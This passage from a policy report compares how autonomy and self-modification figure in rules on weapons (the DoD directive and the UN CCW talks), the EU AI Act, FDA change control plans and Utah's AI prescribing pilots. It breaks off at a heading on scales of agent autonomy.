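The Board proposed replacing levels with a three-part framework, which the Pentagon was still presenting to industry in 2015 (Bornstein 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*). Designers would ask which decisions the computer makes and which people make at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. They would also ask how that division changes during a mission and what trade-offs the design makes. The answers would describe a weapon much better than a single number, but they wouldn't determine which weapons need special approval. The directive needed a cutoff for that, which may be why it uses categories despite the Board's advice.

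### A defensive gun and a loitering munition

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 and that more than twenty other countries have adopted. According to Sari, it searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, without operator input during the engagement. Sari lists two Israeli loitering munitions, the Harpy and HAROP, as similar systems. They circle over an area until they find a target.

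Suppose a ship's gun detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, which will arrive in 20 seconds. The crew switched the gun to automatic when the ship entered dangerous waters, so it fires without their approval. Elsewhere, an army launches a munition that can spend two hours searching an area of 20 by 20 kilometres for vehicles that match the profile of a military truck. After 90 minutes it finds one and dives at it.

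Both weapons are autonomous under the directive. If a scale measured only how much time people have to intervene, the gun would look more worrying, because its crew has at most 20 seconds to stop it, while the munition's operators have 90 minutes to call it back if they have a radio link.

But the gun's crew has much more control over who gets hit. Almost anything flying at a warship that fast is a weapon, nobody is on board a missile, and the gun can only reach things near the ship. The munition's operators have chosen a target description and an area of 400 square kilometres. They don't know which truck the munition will find, or who will be driving it or standing beside it.

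The directive exempts the gun from senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship, while the munition needs both approvals. The exemption depends on what the weapon shoots at, what it protects and whether someone can stop it, not on its autonomy label. The directive therefore already comes close to classifying weapons by control over outcomes.

The difference also depends on how people use the two weapons. A gun near a busy air route could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and its crew would have little time to notice. An army could make the munition much more predictable by limiting it to a ten-minute search for warships over an otherwise empty stretch of sea.

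### Meaningful human control and the Red Cross position

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an attack, and the situations in which armies use them. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to deactivate them in time.

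The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains two of the limits. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are protected. It would also limit attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying only civilians by the time a weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status between launch and impact.

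Limits like these are one way to specify "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners brought into the UN debate in 2013. They meant that a person must understand what the weapon will do in the circumstances and be able to limit it, so pressing a button to approve each strike might not be enough. The UN drafts instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) accepts either phrase but calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control.

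The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's December draft, specified some of what control would involve. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself, and they should be able to deactivate it in time or build in a way for it to disable itself. They should also ensure that it can't significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, "including through real-time machine learning". This narrow rule on self-modification would presumably let a munition learn to fly better in high winds, but not let it widen the area or the range of targets that its commander had set.

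### The UN talks after the 2026 meetings

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its expert group on autonomous weapons met in March 2026 and again from August 31 to September 4, when it adopted its final report.

In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the report's agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target by itself, whatever its designers built it for. As in the Pentagon's directive, a person who chooses a particular formation has selected the target, while one who chooses only a class of objects leaves the selection to the machine. But a test based on capability is stricter than the directive's definition of semi-autonomous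 weapons, which depends on how the military intends to use them.

Governments still disagreed about what should follow from the description. Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to human control created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the discussion a week later, in which Russia saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but wanted treaty negotiations to start from the agreed text.

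JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to start negotiations at the treaty's review conference, which ended on November 21. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The conference instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

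### Would a bright line be easier to agree on and check?

A practical argument for a ban based on autonomy alone is that a treaty among 128 countries may need a simple test, and whether a weapon can choose and attack a target by itself is a yes-or-no question about a machine. Judging whether a commander had meaningful control over an attack is harder because it depends on what the commander knew and could foresee, and governments will tend to judge their own commanders generously.

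The Geneva talks partly support this argument, because governments agreed on a description of autonomous weapons but still dispute what human control requires. But it's easier to agree on a description when nothing is banned yet. The description is broad enough to cover the Phalanx, and the countries that rely on such guns are unlikely to give them up. A ban they could accept would need a second criterion. The ICRC proposes using whether the weapon targets people, which is also a bright line.

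Autonomy may not be easy to verify either. The same munition could need human approval to attack under one software setting but not under another, and its owner could change the setting after an inspection. A capability test helps because it covers any weapon that has the autonomous setting, even if the owner promises not to use it, but inspectors would still need access to the software. Some limits on use are easier to check. If a munition carries only enough fuel for ten minutes, an inspector can be fairly sure it won't search for longer than that.

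## The EU AI Act: autonomy in the definition, use in the risk tiers

Governments at the UN agreed on a broad description of autonomous weapons but not on which to restrict. The European Union has done both for civilian AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. How strictly the Act regulates a system then depends on the system's purpose.

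### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". For stated or implicit objectives, the system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing this wording, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

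The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, first published in February 2025, explain how the Commission reads each phrase of the definition. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Commission's autonomy condition requires only "some degree of independence of actions" from people, which excludes systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that waits for someone to type in every input still meets the condition, as long as it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. A CV scorer that does nothing until a recruiter uploads a file therefore qualifies, as does a driverless taxi. Autonomy above this minimum doesn't affect whether the definition applies.

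Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". The guidelines describe it as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input may later give a different result. A model that keeps learning and a model frozen at release can both be AI systems.

The Act's definition separates AI systems from other software mainly by whether they infer. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, so the nightly deletion script falls outside it, even though it runs unsupervised. The guidelines also exclude ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards, a chess program that searches moves using a hand-written scoring formula, and a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. But they include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors wrote down. In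 practice, it is hard to distinguish software that executes rules from software that infers from written knowledge.

### What decides the risk tier

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are the next level and face the strictest requirements, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements. The rest, which make up most AI systems, face almost no requirements.

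A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and essential services. Neither criterion depends on how autonomous the system is. The 2026 amendments clarify that a component isn't a safety component if its only purpose is automation or convenience.

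The provider (roughly, the company that develops the system) determines the class by stating an "intended purpose". SAE's rule for cars similarly bases a feature's level on the maker's design intention, but the Act takes the purpose from material an authority can read, namely the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. Under a rule like this, California could have used Tesla's website as evidence against the company's letters.

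A provider can keep an Annex III system out of the high-risk class by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The draft guidelines, as quoted by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), don't let a provider claim that a system is low risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", so adding an "approve" button would not be enough. The type of human involvement can still help to show that the task is narrow or preparatory.

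Providers make this assessment themselves, supervised by national authorities. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, so outsiders can at least see the claim. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form, but authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

### A tool that ranks applicants and an agent that books travel

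Suppose an employer gets 2,000 applications for 20 jobs and scores them with a model trained on its past hiring records. The model hasn't changed since release. A recruiter reads the 100 highest-scoring applications and chooses whom to interview. Another employee at the company asks an AI agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon for under €900. The agent searches 30 websites, compares fares, pays with a company card, and rebooks when the airline cancels the flight, all without asking anyone.

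Both are AI systems under the Act, but only the scoring tool is high-risk. Annex III lists the recruitment and selection of people among its high-risk uses, and the European Commission gives almost the same tool as an example on its help pages. Recruiters in that example can override the rankings, but the system is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks doesn't apply, because it excludes systems that profile people, and scoring someone's suitability for a job is profiling.

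Booking travel isn't on the list and the agent isn't a safety component, so the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it, although it is much more autonomous than the scoring tool. Its provider may still have to make sure that people the agent contacts, such as hotel clerks, know they are dealing with AI. The company that made the underlying model may have separate duties.

This result makes sense if the aim is to track harm. The recruiter never reads 1,900 of the applications, and the people who sent them probably won't learn why they failed or be able to do anything about it. If the agent books the wrong flight, the customer will usually notice and may be able to get a refund. The scoring tool has more control over outcomes, even though it can't act by itself.

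Classifying by use also has problems. If the provider markets the same agent as an assistant for any office task and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would treat it as high-risk, even for a customer who only uses it to book flights. But an agent built only to book travel stays out of the high-risk class no matter how much money it can spend. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it, but only after someone has recognised that they are dangerous.

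A much simpler scoring tool could also fall outside the Act. If a manager wrote a rule that gave each applicant five points per year of experience and ten for a degree, software that only executed that rule would probably not be an AI system, even though it could reject the same 1,900 people.

### Where autonomy and learning return

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight in proportion to each system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act gives no scale for measuring autonomy, so the provider has to judge how much oversight is enough. Article 14 applies to the scoring tool, which is high-risk, but not to the travel agent.

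Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose the employer retrains its scoring tool every month on the performance of the people it has hired. The new data won't show how rejected applicants would have performed. If the tool wrongly gives low scores to people with career breaks, few of them will be hired, so the data will contain little evidence of the error.

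A high-risk system must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the modification, that company takes on the provider's duties.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The scoring tool's provider could document a plan for monthly retraining that sets a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between the scores of men and women. Retraining within those limits would need no new assessment. Changing the tool to analyze facial expressions in video interviews would fall outside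 the plan. The United States has a similar arrangement for planned changes to medical devices.

This is a good way to regulate self-modification, because it allows learning and focuses on changes that nobody has assessed. It works best for changes to weights, since a provider can test each new version before using it. But the Act doesn't say whether an agent "continues to learn" when it adds notes to its memory file and its weights stay the same.

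Autonomy also appears in the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The most powerful count as models "with systemic risk", and their providers must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its size, its training data, how many businesses use it and its capabilities. The capabilities criterion includes the model's ability to learn new tasks, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

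"Autonomy" here is close to what this report calls capability, because a model has no permitted autonomy until someone deploys it. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, also mentions the risk that models will copy themselves or train other models. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing the last form of self-modification, helping to build a successor. Some AI companies have set their own thresholds for that form.

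### The timetable and the guidance on agents

Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the first eight bans |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
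| December 2, 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Systems on the market before the high-risk rules start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An employer could keep using a scoring tool released in November 2027 without the new safeguards as long as its design stays the same, which gives the provider a reason not to improve it. The amending law doesn't specify whether a system's own learning counts as a design change.

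Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models will depend heavily on a small staff. The Commission can now demand access to the most advanced models, but its evaluation unit had 36 people, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The Commission's main guidance on agents so far is in the draft classification guidelines of May 2026, which were open for comment until June 23 (see McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. Suppose one agent collects CVs, a second summarises them and a third ranks the candidates. The system's supplier couldn't avoid the high-risk class by arguing that the first two agents only do clerical work, because the three together select people for jobs.

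The Digital Omnibus also mentions agents, in a list of codes. The independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems use these codes to show which kinds of system they are competent to assess. One code covers AI systems that learn from their environment, and another covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". Autonomy and learning therefore help determine who is qualified to inspect a system, but they don't change the duties that apply to it. Among the uses in Annex III, the codes currently cover only biometric systems, so no such body would examine a hiring agent.

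### Are "levels of autonomy" a fallacy?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven official and industry descriptions of agentic AI with the technical documentation of six developers. They call the idea of levels of autonomy a fallacy and count the AI Act among the texts that rely on it. In their view, a chatbot doesn't become an agent through a gradual reduction in human involvement. It becomes one when a developer puts the model in a loop:

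1. The model generates text.
2. The surrounding software reads the text as a command, such as a request to search for flights.
3. The software runs the command on an outside service.
4. It adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until some condition ends it.

Osmond and Jego are right that this is a change in kind. A chatbot that can only answer questions can recommend a bad flight, but it can't buy one. A regulator who looks only at how often a person is present could miss the difference.

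But loops also vary by degree. Three AI travel agents could run the same loop with the same tools, yet one might ask before every payment, another only for payments above €200, and the third never. Loops can also differ in how many steps they run, how long they last, and whether they can change records or only read them. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the action. A developer can remove that step for some actions and keep it for others, which makes autonomy a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego also refer to "Level 3" agents when they warn that some definitions leave these out.

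The fallacy, if it is one, has little effect on the Act's definition, which covers both the chatbot and the agent. It matters more for Article 14, which requires providers to match oversight to a level of autonomy that nobody has defined. Osmond and Jego's advice would help there, because an inspector can check which tools an agent has, what it may do with them and when it must ask for permission, without assigning its autonomy a number.

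They also argue that a fixed "intended purpose" doesn't suit agents, because nobody can predict the steps an agent will take. This isn't a serious problem for the travel agent, whose purpose is to book travel whichever websites it visits. It is more serious for a general assistant, whose purpose could be almost anything. The draft guidelines deal with this by treating a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider clearly limits its use.

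They also object that the Act is unclear about companies that take someone else's model, add a loop and connect it to a customer database. This seems overstated, because a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, even if it didn't make the model. A company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose also becomes a provider. It may still be hard to prove whether the model or the loop caused a particular harm.

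Osmond and Jego also argue that agents with a memory don't really learn, because the model's weights are frozen and the software only feeds old text back into it. They direct this criticism at other texts, but it bears on the Act's term "adaptiveness". If the stored notes count as input, the system hasn't changed. If only what the user types counts, the same request can give a different result next month, which fits the Commission's description of adaptiveness. Under either reading, an agent can pick up a bad habit from its notes that affects the customer, even though the weights are frozen.

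### Defining AI by parts that don't change

Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, object that the Act's definition sets the scope of regulators' authority but doesn't specify what they should examine. They want the law to define AI by permanent features, like the three hearts an octopus keeps as it changes colour and shape. They propose the decision model, the data and the interface. Within these, they identify nine issues for regulators, such as biased training data and the protection of vulnerable users.

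The decision model includes the rule that turns a prediction into an action. For the scoring tool, the rule is that the recruiter reads only the top 100 applications. An inspector who tested only the scores' accuracy could miss the effect of that cutoff. With Tomić and Štimac's list, the inspector would also consider the cutoff, the past hiring records and the way the screen presents the ranking. The list could also help with systems below the high-risk class, where biased data can do harm but the Act requires little.

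As a definition, though, the three parts do little to distinguish one system from another. The scoring tool, the travel agent and a spam filter all have a decision model, data and an interface. The manager's points formula arguably has all three too, and the Act probably excludes it. Tomić and Štimac present their framework as a complement to the risk tiers, and it works better as an inspection checklist than as a regulatory axis.

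The list may not be as permanent as Tomić and Štimac hope, either. The travel agent is risky mainly because it can use a payment card and thirty websites, but tools and permissions don't clearly fit any of the three parts. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and suggest that infrastructure could be added. The Act's looser wording has held up better in this respect, since it covered agents without an amendment.

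## Medical AI: approving changes in advance and loosening oversight in stages

The US has a counterpart for medical devices to the EU's exemption for changes planned in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many AI devices before companies can sell them, and when it authorises a device, it can also approve some future updates. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls this the most developed reference point outside the Act. Utah is experimenting with autonomy instead. It lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments, and physicians check less of its work as it treats more patients.

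### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA authorises the version of a device that the maker tested. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that makers generally have to file again when a device on the market needs changes. This rule is tolerable for an artificial hip, whose design may stay the same for years, but inconvenient for software that its maker could improve every few months. The rule hardly works at all for software that changes by itself. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that a learning algorithm could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

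A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input until its maker releases a new version, while an adaptive algorithm changes as it takes in new data during use. Suppose an adaptive scan reader learns from the corrections of a hospital's radiologists. After a year, the original tests can't show whether it has become better than the version the FDA reviewed or has learned one radiologist's habit of overlooking small tumours.

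In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing a "predetermined change control plan". When a maker first applied to sell a device, it would describe the changes it planned to make to the device and how it would test them. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker doesn't need a new application for a change that follows a plan the FDA has approved or cleared.

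*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) set out the three parts a plan should contain. The current version, reissued in August 2025, keeps those parts and is no "blanket permission for autonomous learning", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The FDA also intends to finish guidance on such plans for medical devices in general, which it lists in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

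### What a change plan contains

A plan begins by describing the changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on data from more patients, accepting images from another brand of scanner, or improving results for a group that had few patients in the original data. The maker must also state how often it will update the device, whether every hospital will get the same update, and whether a person or the software will install it.

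The next part is a protocol for making and testing each change, which covers the new data, retraining, tests and release. The maker must keep the test data away from the people and software doing the training, and must set the passing marks in advance. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the maker must record the failure and must not release that version.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the previous version and the original. Without the comparison to the original, a device could get worse in small steps. If each update were allowed to be two percentage points less accurate than the previous version, five updates could lower a device's accuracy from 92 to 82 percent without any of them failing the test.

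The last part assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Two harmless changes may interact badly, for example if one makes a monitor more sensitive and the other shortens the delay before its alarm sounds.

Whatever the test results, a change has to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA's guidance gives several invented examples of changes that would need a new application:

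- A program that helps doctors assess skin lesions could move to new smartphones under its plan, but the maker couldn't offer it directly to patients.
- A program that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays couldn't add a feature for spotting collapsed lungs, even if the feature was just as accurate.
- A program that recommends ventilator settings couldn't use a planned update if the maker had judged the results against a different standard from the one in the plan.

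The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

### A scan reader with a floor under its sensitivity

The figures in this example are invented. A program reads head scans and flags those that may show bleeding. Its plan lets the maker retrain it twice a year on scans from the same types of machine. Each new version must have a sensitivity (the share of bleeds it catches) of at least 90 percent and a specificity (the share of healthy scans it leaves unflagged) of at least 85 percent. The maker tests each version on 1,000 scans kept out of training, 200 of which show bleeding.

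| Version | Bleeds caught, of 200 | Healthy scans left unflagged, of 800 | Correct in total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 184 (92%) | 704 (88%) | 888 | Authorised |
| First retraining | 186 (93%) | 720 (90%) | 906 | Released under the plan |
| Second retraining | 178 (89%) | 752 (94%) | 930 | Not released |

The second retraining produced the most accurate version overall, but that version missed 22 bleeds, eight more than the previous one. A missed bleed can kill someone, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time. A minimum sensitivity requirement accounts for this difference, unlike a single accuracy score.

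The released version might still be below the 90 percent floor, however. The test included only 200 bleeds, so a measured sensitivity of 93 percent is compatible with a true sensitivity of anywhere from about 89 to 96 percent. A stricter plan would require the bottom of that range to exceed 90 percent, which would take a larger test set or a better program.

If the maker later wants the program to flag skull fractures too, it has to apply again. The plan covers finding bleeds.

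### A real plan, and how few there are

The program Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it with a change plan. In July 2026, a team that included its maker, IMVARIA, reported on a single planned change in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). The original version used only the scan, while the new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung measurement is missing, the program uses the original version.

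The update had to keep sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent, and do no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent, which means the update detected the disease in three more patients, and specificity rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. The update passed easily, but the gains were too small to show that it is better than the original.

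The test was also weakened by its use of the same 300 patients IMVARIA had used to get the original program authorised. A company that already knows how its program did on a set of patients can end up favouring changes that suit those patients. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will guard against this when they use test data more than once. The patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show how an update will perform on this year's scanners and patients, which is why monitoring after release matters.

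Few devices have a plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4 percent, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, more than half of them in radiology. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but by either count the great majority of makers still have to file again for a significant change or avoid making one.

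Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers are still unidentified. The low number also means there is little experience yet of how well the plans work. Outsiders can check only part of what exists, since just 72 percent of the plans had all four elements that the researchers looked for in public documents (the list of changes, the test protocol, the way of notifying users and the risk assessment). The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine updates that followed an authorised plan, so the maker normally judges whether its own update passed the tests.

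Devices that keep learning in use, with no fixed releases, are rarer still. Healthcare Dive reported that every AI device on the US market was locked as of December 2024, and it is unclear whether that has changed. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but it warns that they add complexity and suggests that makers limit how far the software can change. Fibresolve went from one fixed version to another. So far, the plans have mostly made it easier for companies to modify their devices, and there is little evidence that devices are modifying themselves.

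### Utah's acne pilot

A change plan lets a device change while its job stays the same, and Utah's pilot lets an AI system do the same job with increasing autonomy.

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne, in a pilot with three stages (Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reported the announcement). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical drugs, which patients put on their skin. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the service starts at $4.99 a month and physician review loosens as follows:

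1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a sample each week.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the step from the first stage to the second is roughly a move from level 5 to level 7. But Utah negotiated a contract for one product rather than giving Nolla's AI a level and deriving duties from it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months, and only for the services in Nolla's proposal. All parties must sign any amendment. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's output, and it can't imply in its advertising that the state endorses the product.

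The agreement also provides for reports to the state and statistical checks, and lets state-vetted outside auditors see de-identified patient data for this purpose. That is better than relying on the company's word, as California mostly had to do with Tesla.

### What each loosening rests on

The first 100 patients can reveal common mistakes but may not reveal rare ones. If the AI often prescribes a cream to people who are allergic to it, a physician should notice within days. But even if the AI makes no serious error in 100 patients, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit is about 0.6 percent.

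These limits also assume that the reviewers catch every error, which automation bias makes unlikely. A better test would compare the AI's answer with the treatment physicians choose without seeing it. Even that would measure agreement with physicians, not whether patients got better. Acne treatments usually take weeks to work, so the AI could start prescribing without approval before anyone knows how the first 100 patients did.

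Weekly samples are weaker evidence about each patient, but they can show a change over time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and a physician checks 20. The physician will find a wrong one about every five weeks. That may be enough to notice a serious fault in the system, but the physician won't check most of the wrong prescriptions, so the patients who receive them will have to notice the errors themselves.

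A patient count is also evidence only about the version that treated those patients. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews would provide little evidence about the new one, and physicians would by then be checking only samples. An FDA-style plan would require the new version to pass a fixed test before it was used. The state could also send each new version back to the first stage.

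The short list of drugs probably protects patients more than the reviews do. At worst, the wrong acne cream usually irritates the skin, and the patient can stop using it. The list excludes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. If the list included it, 100 approvals would be far too little evidence for letting the AI prescribe alone.

Utah's earlier pilot shows how much the list matters. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs and that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The real-time review averages barely more than one patient per drug. The law firm Dinsmore describes a stricter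 rule in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, with 250 checked renewals for each class of drugs and random checks of about 10 percent after that. The stricter rule would give much better evidence, because an AI that handles blood pressure pills well may still be bad at antidepressants.

The main figure published before the Doctronic pilot began was the company's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were in the other 1 percent. They could range from something trivial, such as renewing a prescription for 90 days instead of 60, to renewing a drug that has begun to damage the patient's kidneys.

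In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass difficult cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. It described its task as judging whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". Hooper Lundy noted that the incidents reported by then ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, though a few months of renewals can't rule out rare and serious harm.

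Outside critics object to the pilot's direction as well as its details. Robert Steinbrook of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Doctronic pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice", while N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, was not very worried about it (both quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). They may be judging different things, since renewing a stable patient's usual pills is fairly safe and most of the danger Steinbrook describes lies in what states might allow next.

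### Limits on change instead of a ranking

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Neither the FDA nor Utah ranks products by how autonomous they are or how much they modify themselves. A locked device and an adaptive one can be in the same class, and each can have a change plan. Whether updates are automatic affects how closely the FDA looks at the plan, but doesn't raise the device's class. The plan limits which changes are permitted and sets the results that each new version must achieve.

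This approach does well on most of the tests for a regulatory axis. An inspector can check whether a device reaches 90 percent sensitivity on a fixed set of scans, provided that the maker hands over the records. The result is hard to game if someone else holds the test data, though under the current plans the maker usually does. Test performance tracks harm much more closely than the frequency of retraining would, since a device that never changes can also become dangerous when a hospital buys new scanners or its patients change. When a version fails, the maker clearly has to act, because it can't release that version.

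The main objection is that medical devices are an unusually easy case. Fibresolve is used to answer one question, and surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7 percent of its test patients, which helped to establish the right answer. Even in this narrow field, the right answer is hard to determine because experts who read the same scans agree only moderately often. An AI agent that writes code, answers email and books travel has no comparable test set. If it also keeps notes between tasks, nobody could run a full test after each task.

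Broad systems can also acquire abilities that nobody planned for. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that it can now predict instability. The maker has to apply again before offering the new function. This requirement works because the maker controls what the monitor displays, but users of a general-purpose model can discover a new ability and start using it before the developer knows it exists.

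Parts of the approach would still work for general agents. A developer can test each new model before release and treat a new kind of task as a reason for a new review. But the harder it is to measure a system's results, the more a regulator has to rely on limiting what the system can do. For such an agent, this would mean limits on its tools, its spending and the records it can change, much as Nolla's AI can prescribe creams but not capsules.

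## AI agents: scales of autonomy and the proposal to certify them

No fixed test can cover everything a general-purpose agent might do, so researchers and companies have tried ranking them by autonomy instead. At least five scales appeared in 2025 and 2026, and one came with a proposal for outside bodies to certify each agent's level. The same agent often ranks differently from one scale to another because the scales measure different things.

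### One coding agent at five levels

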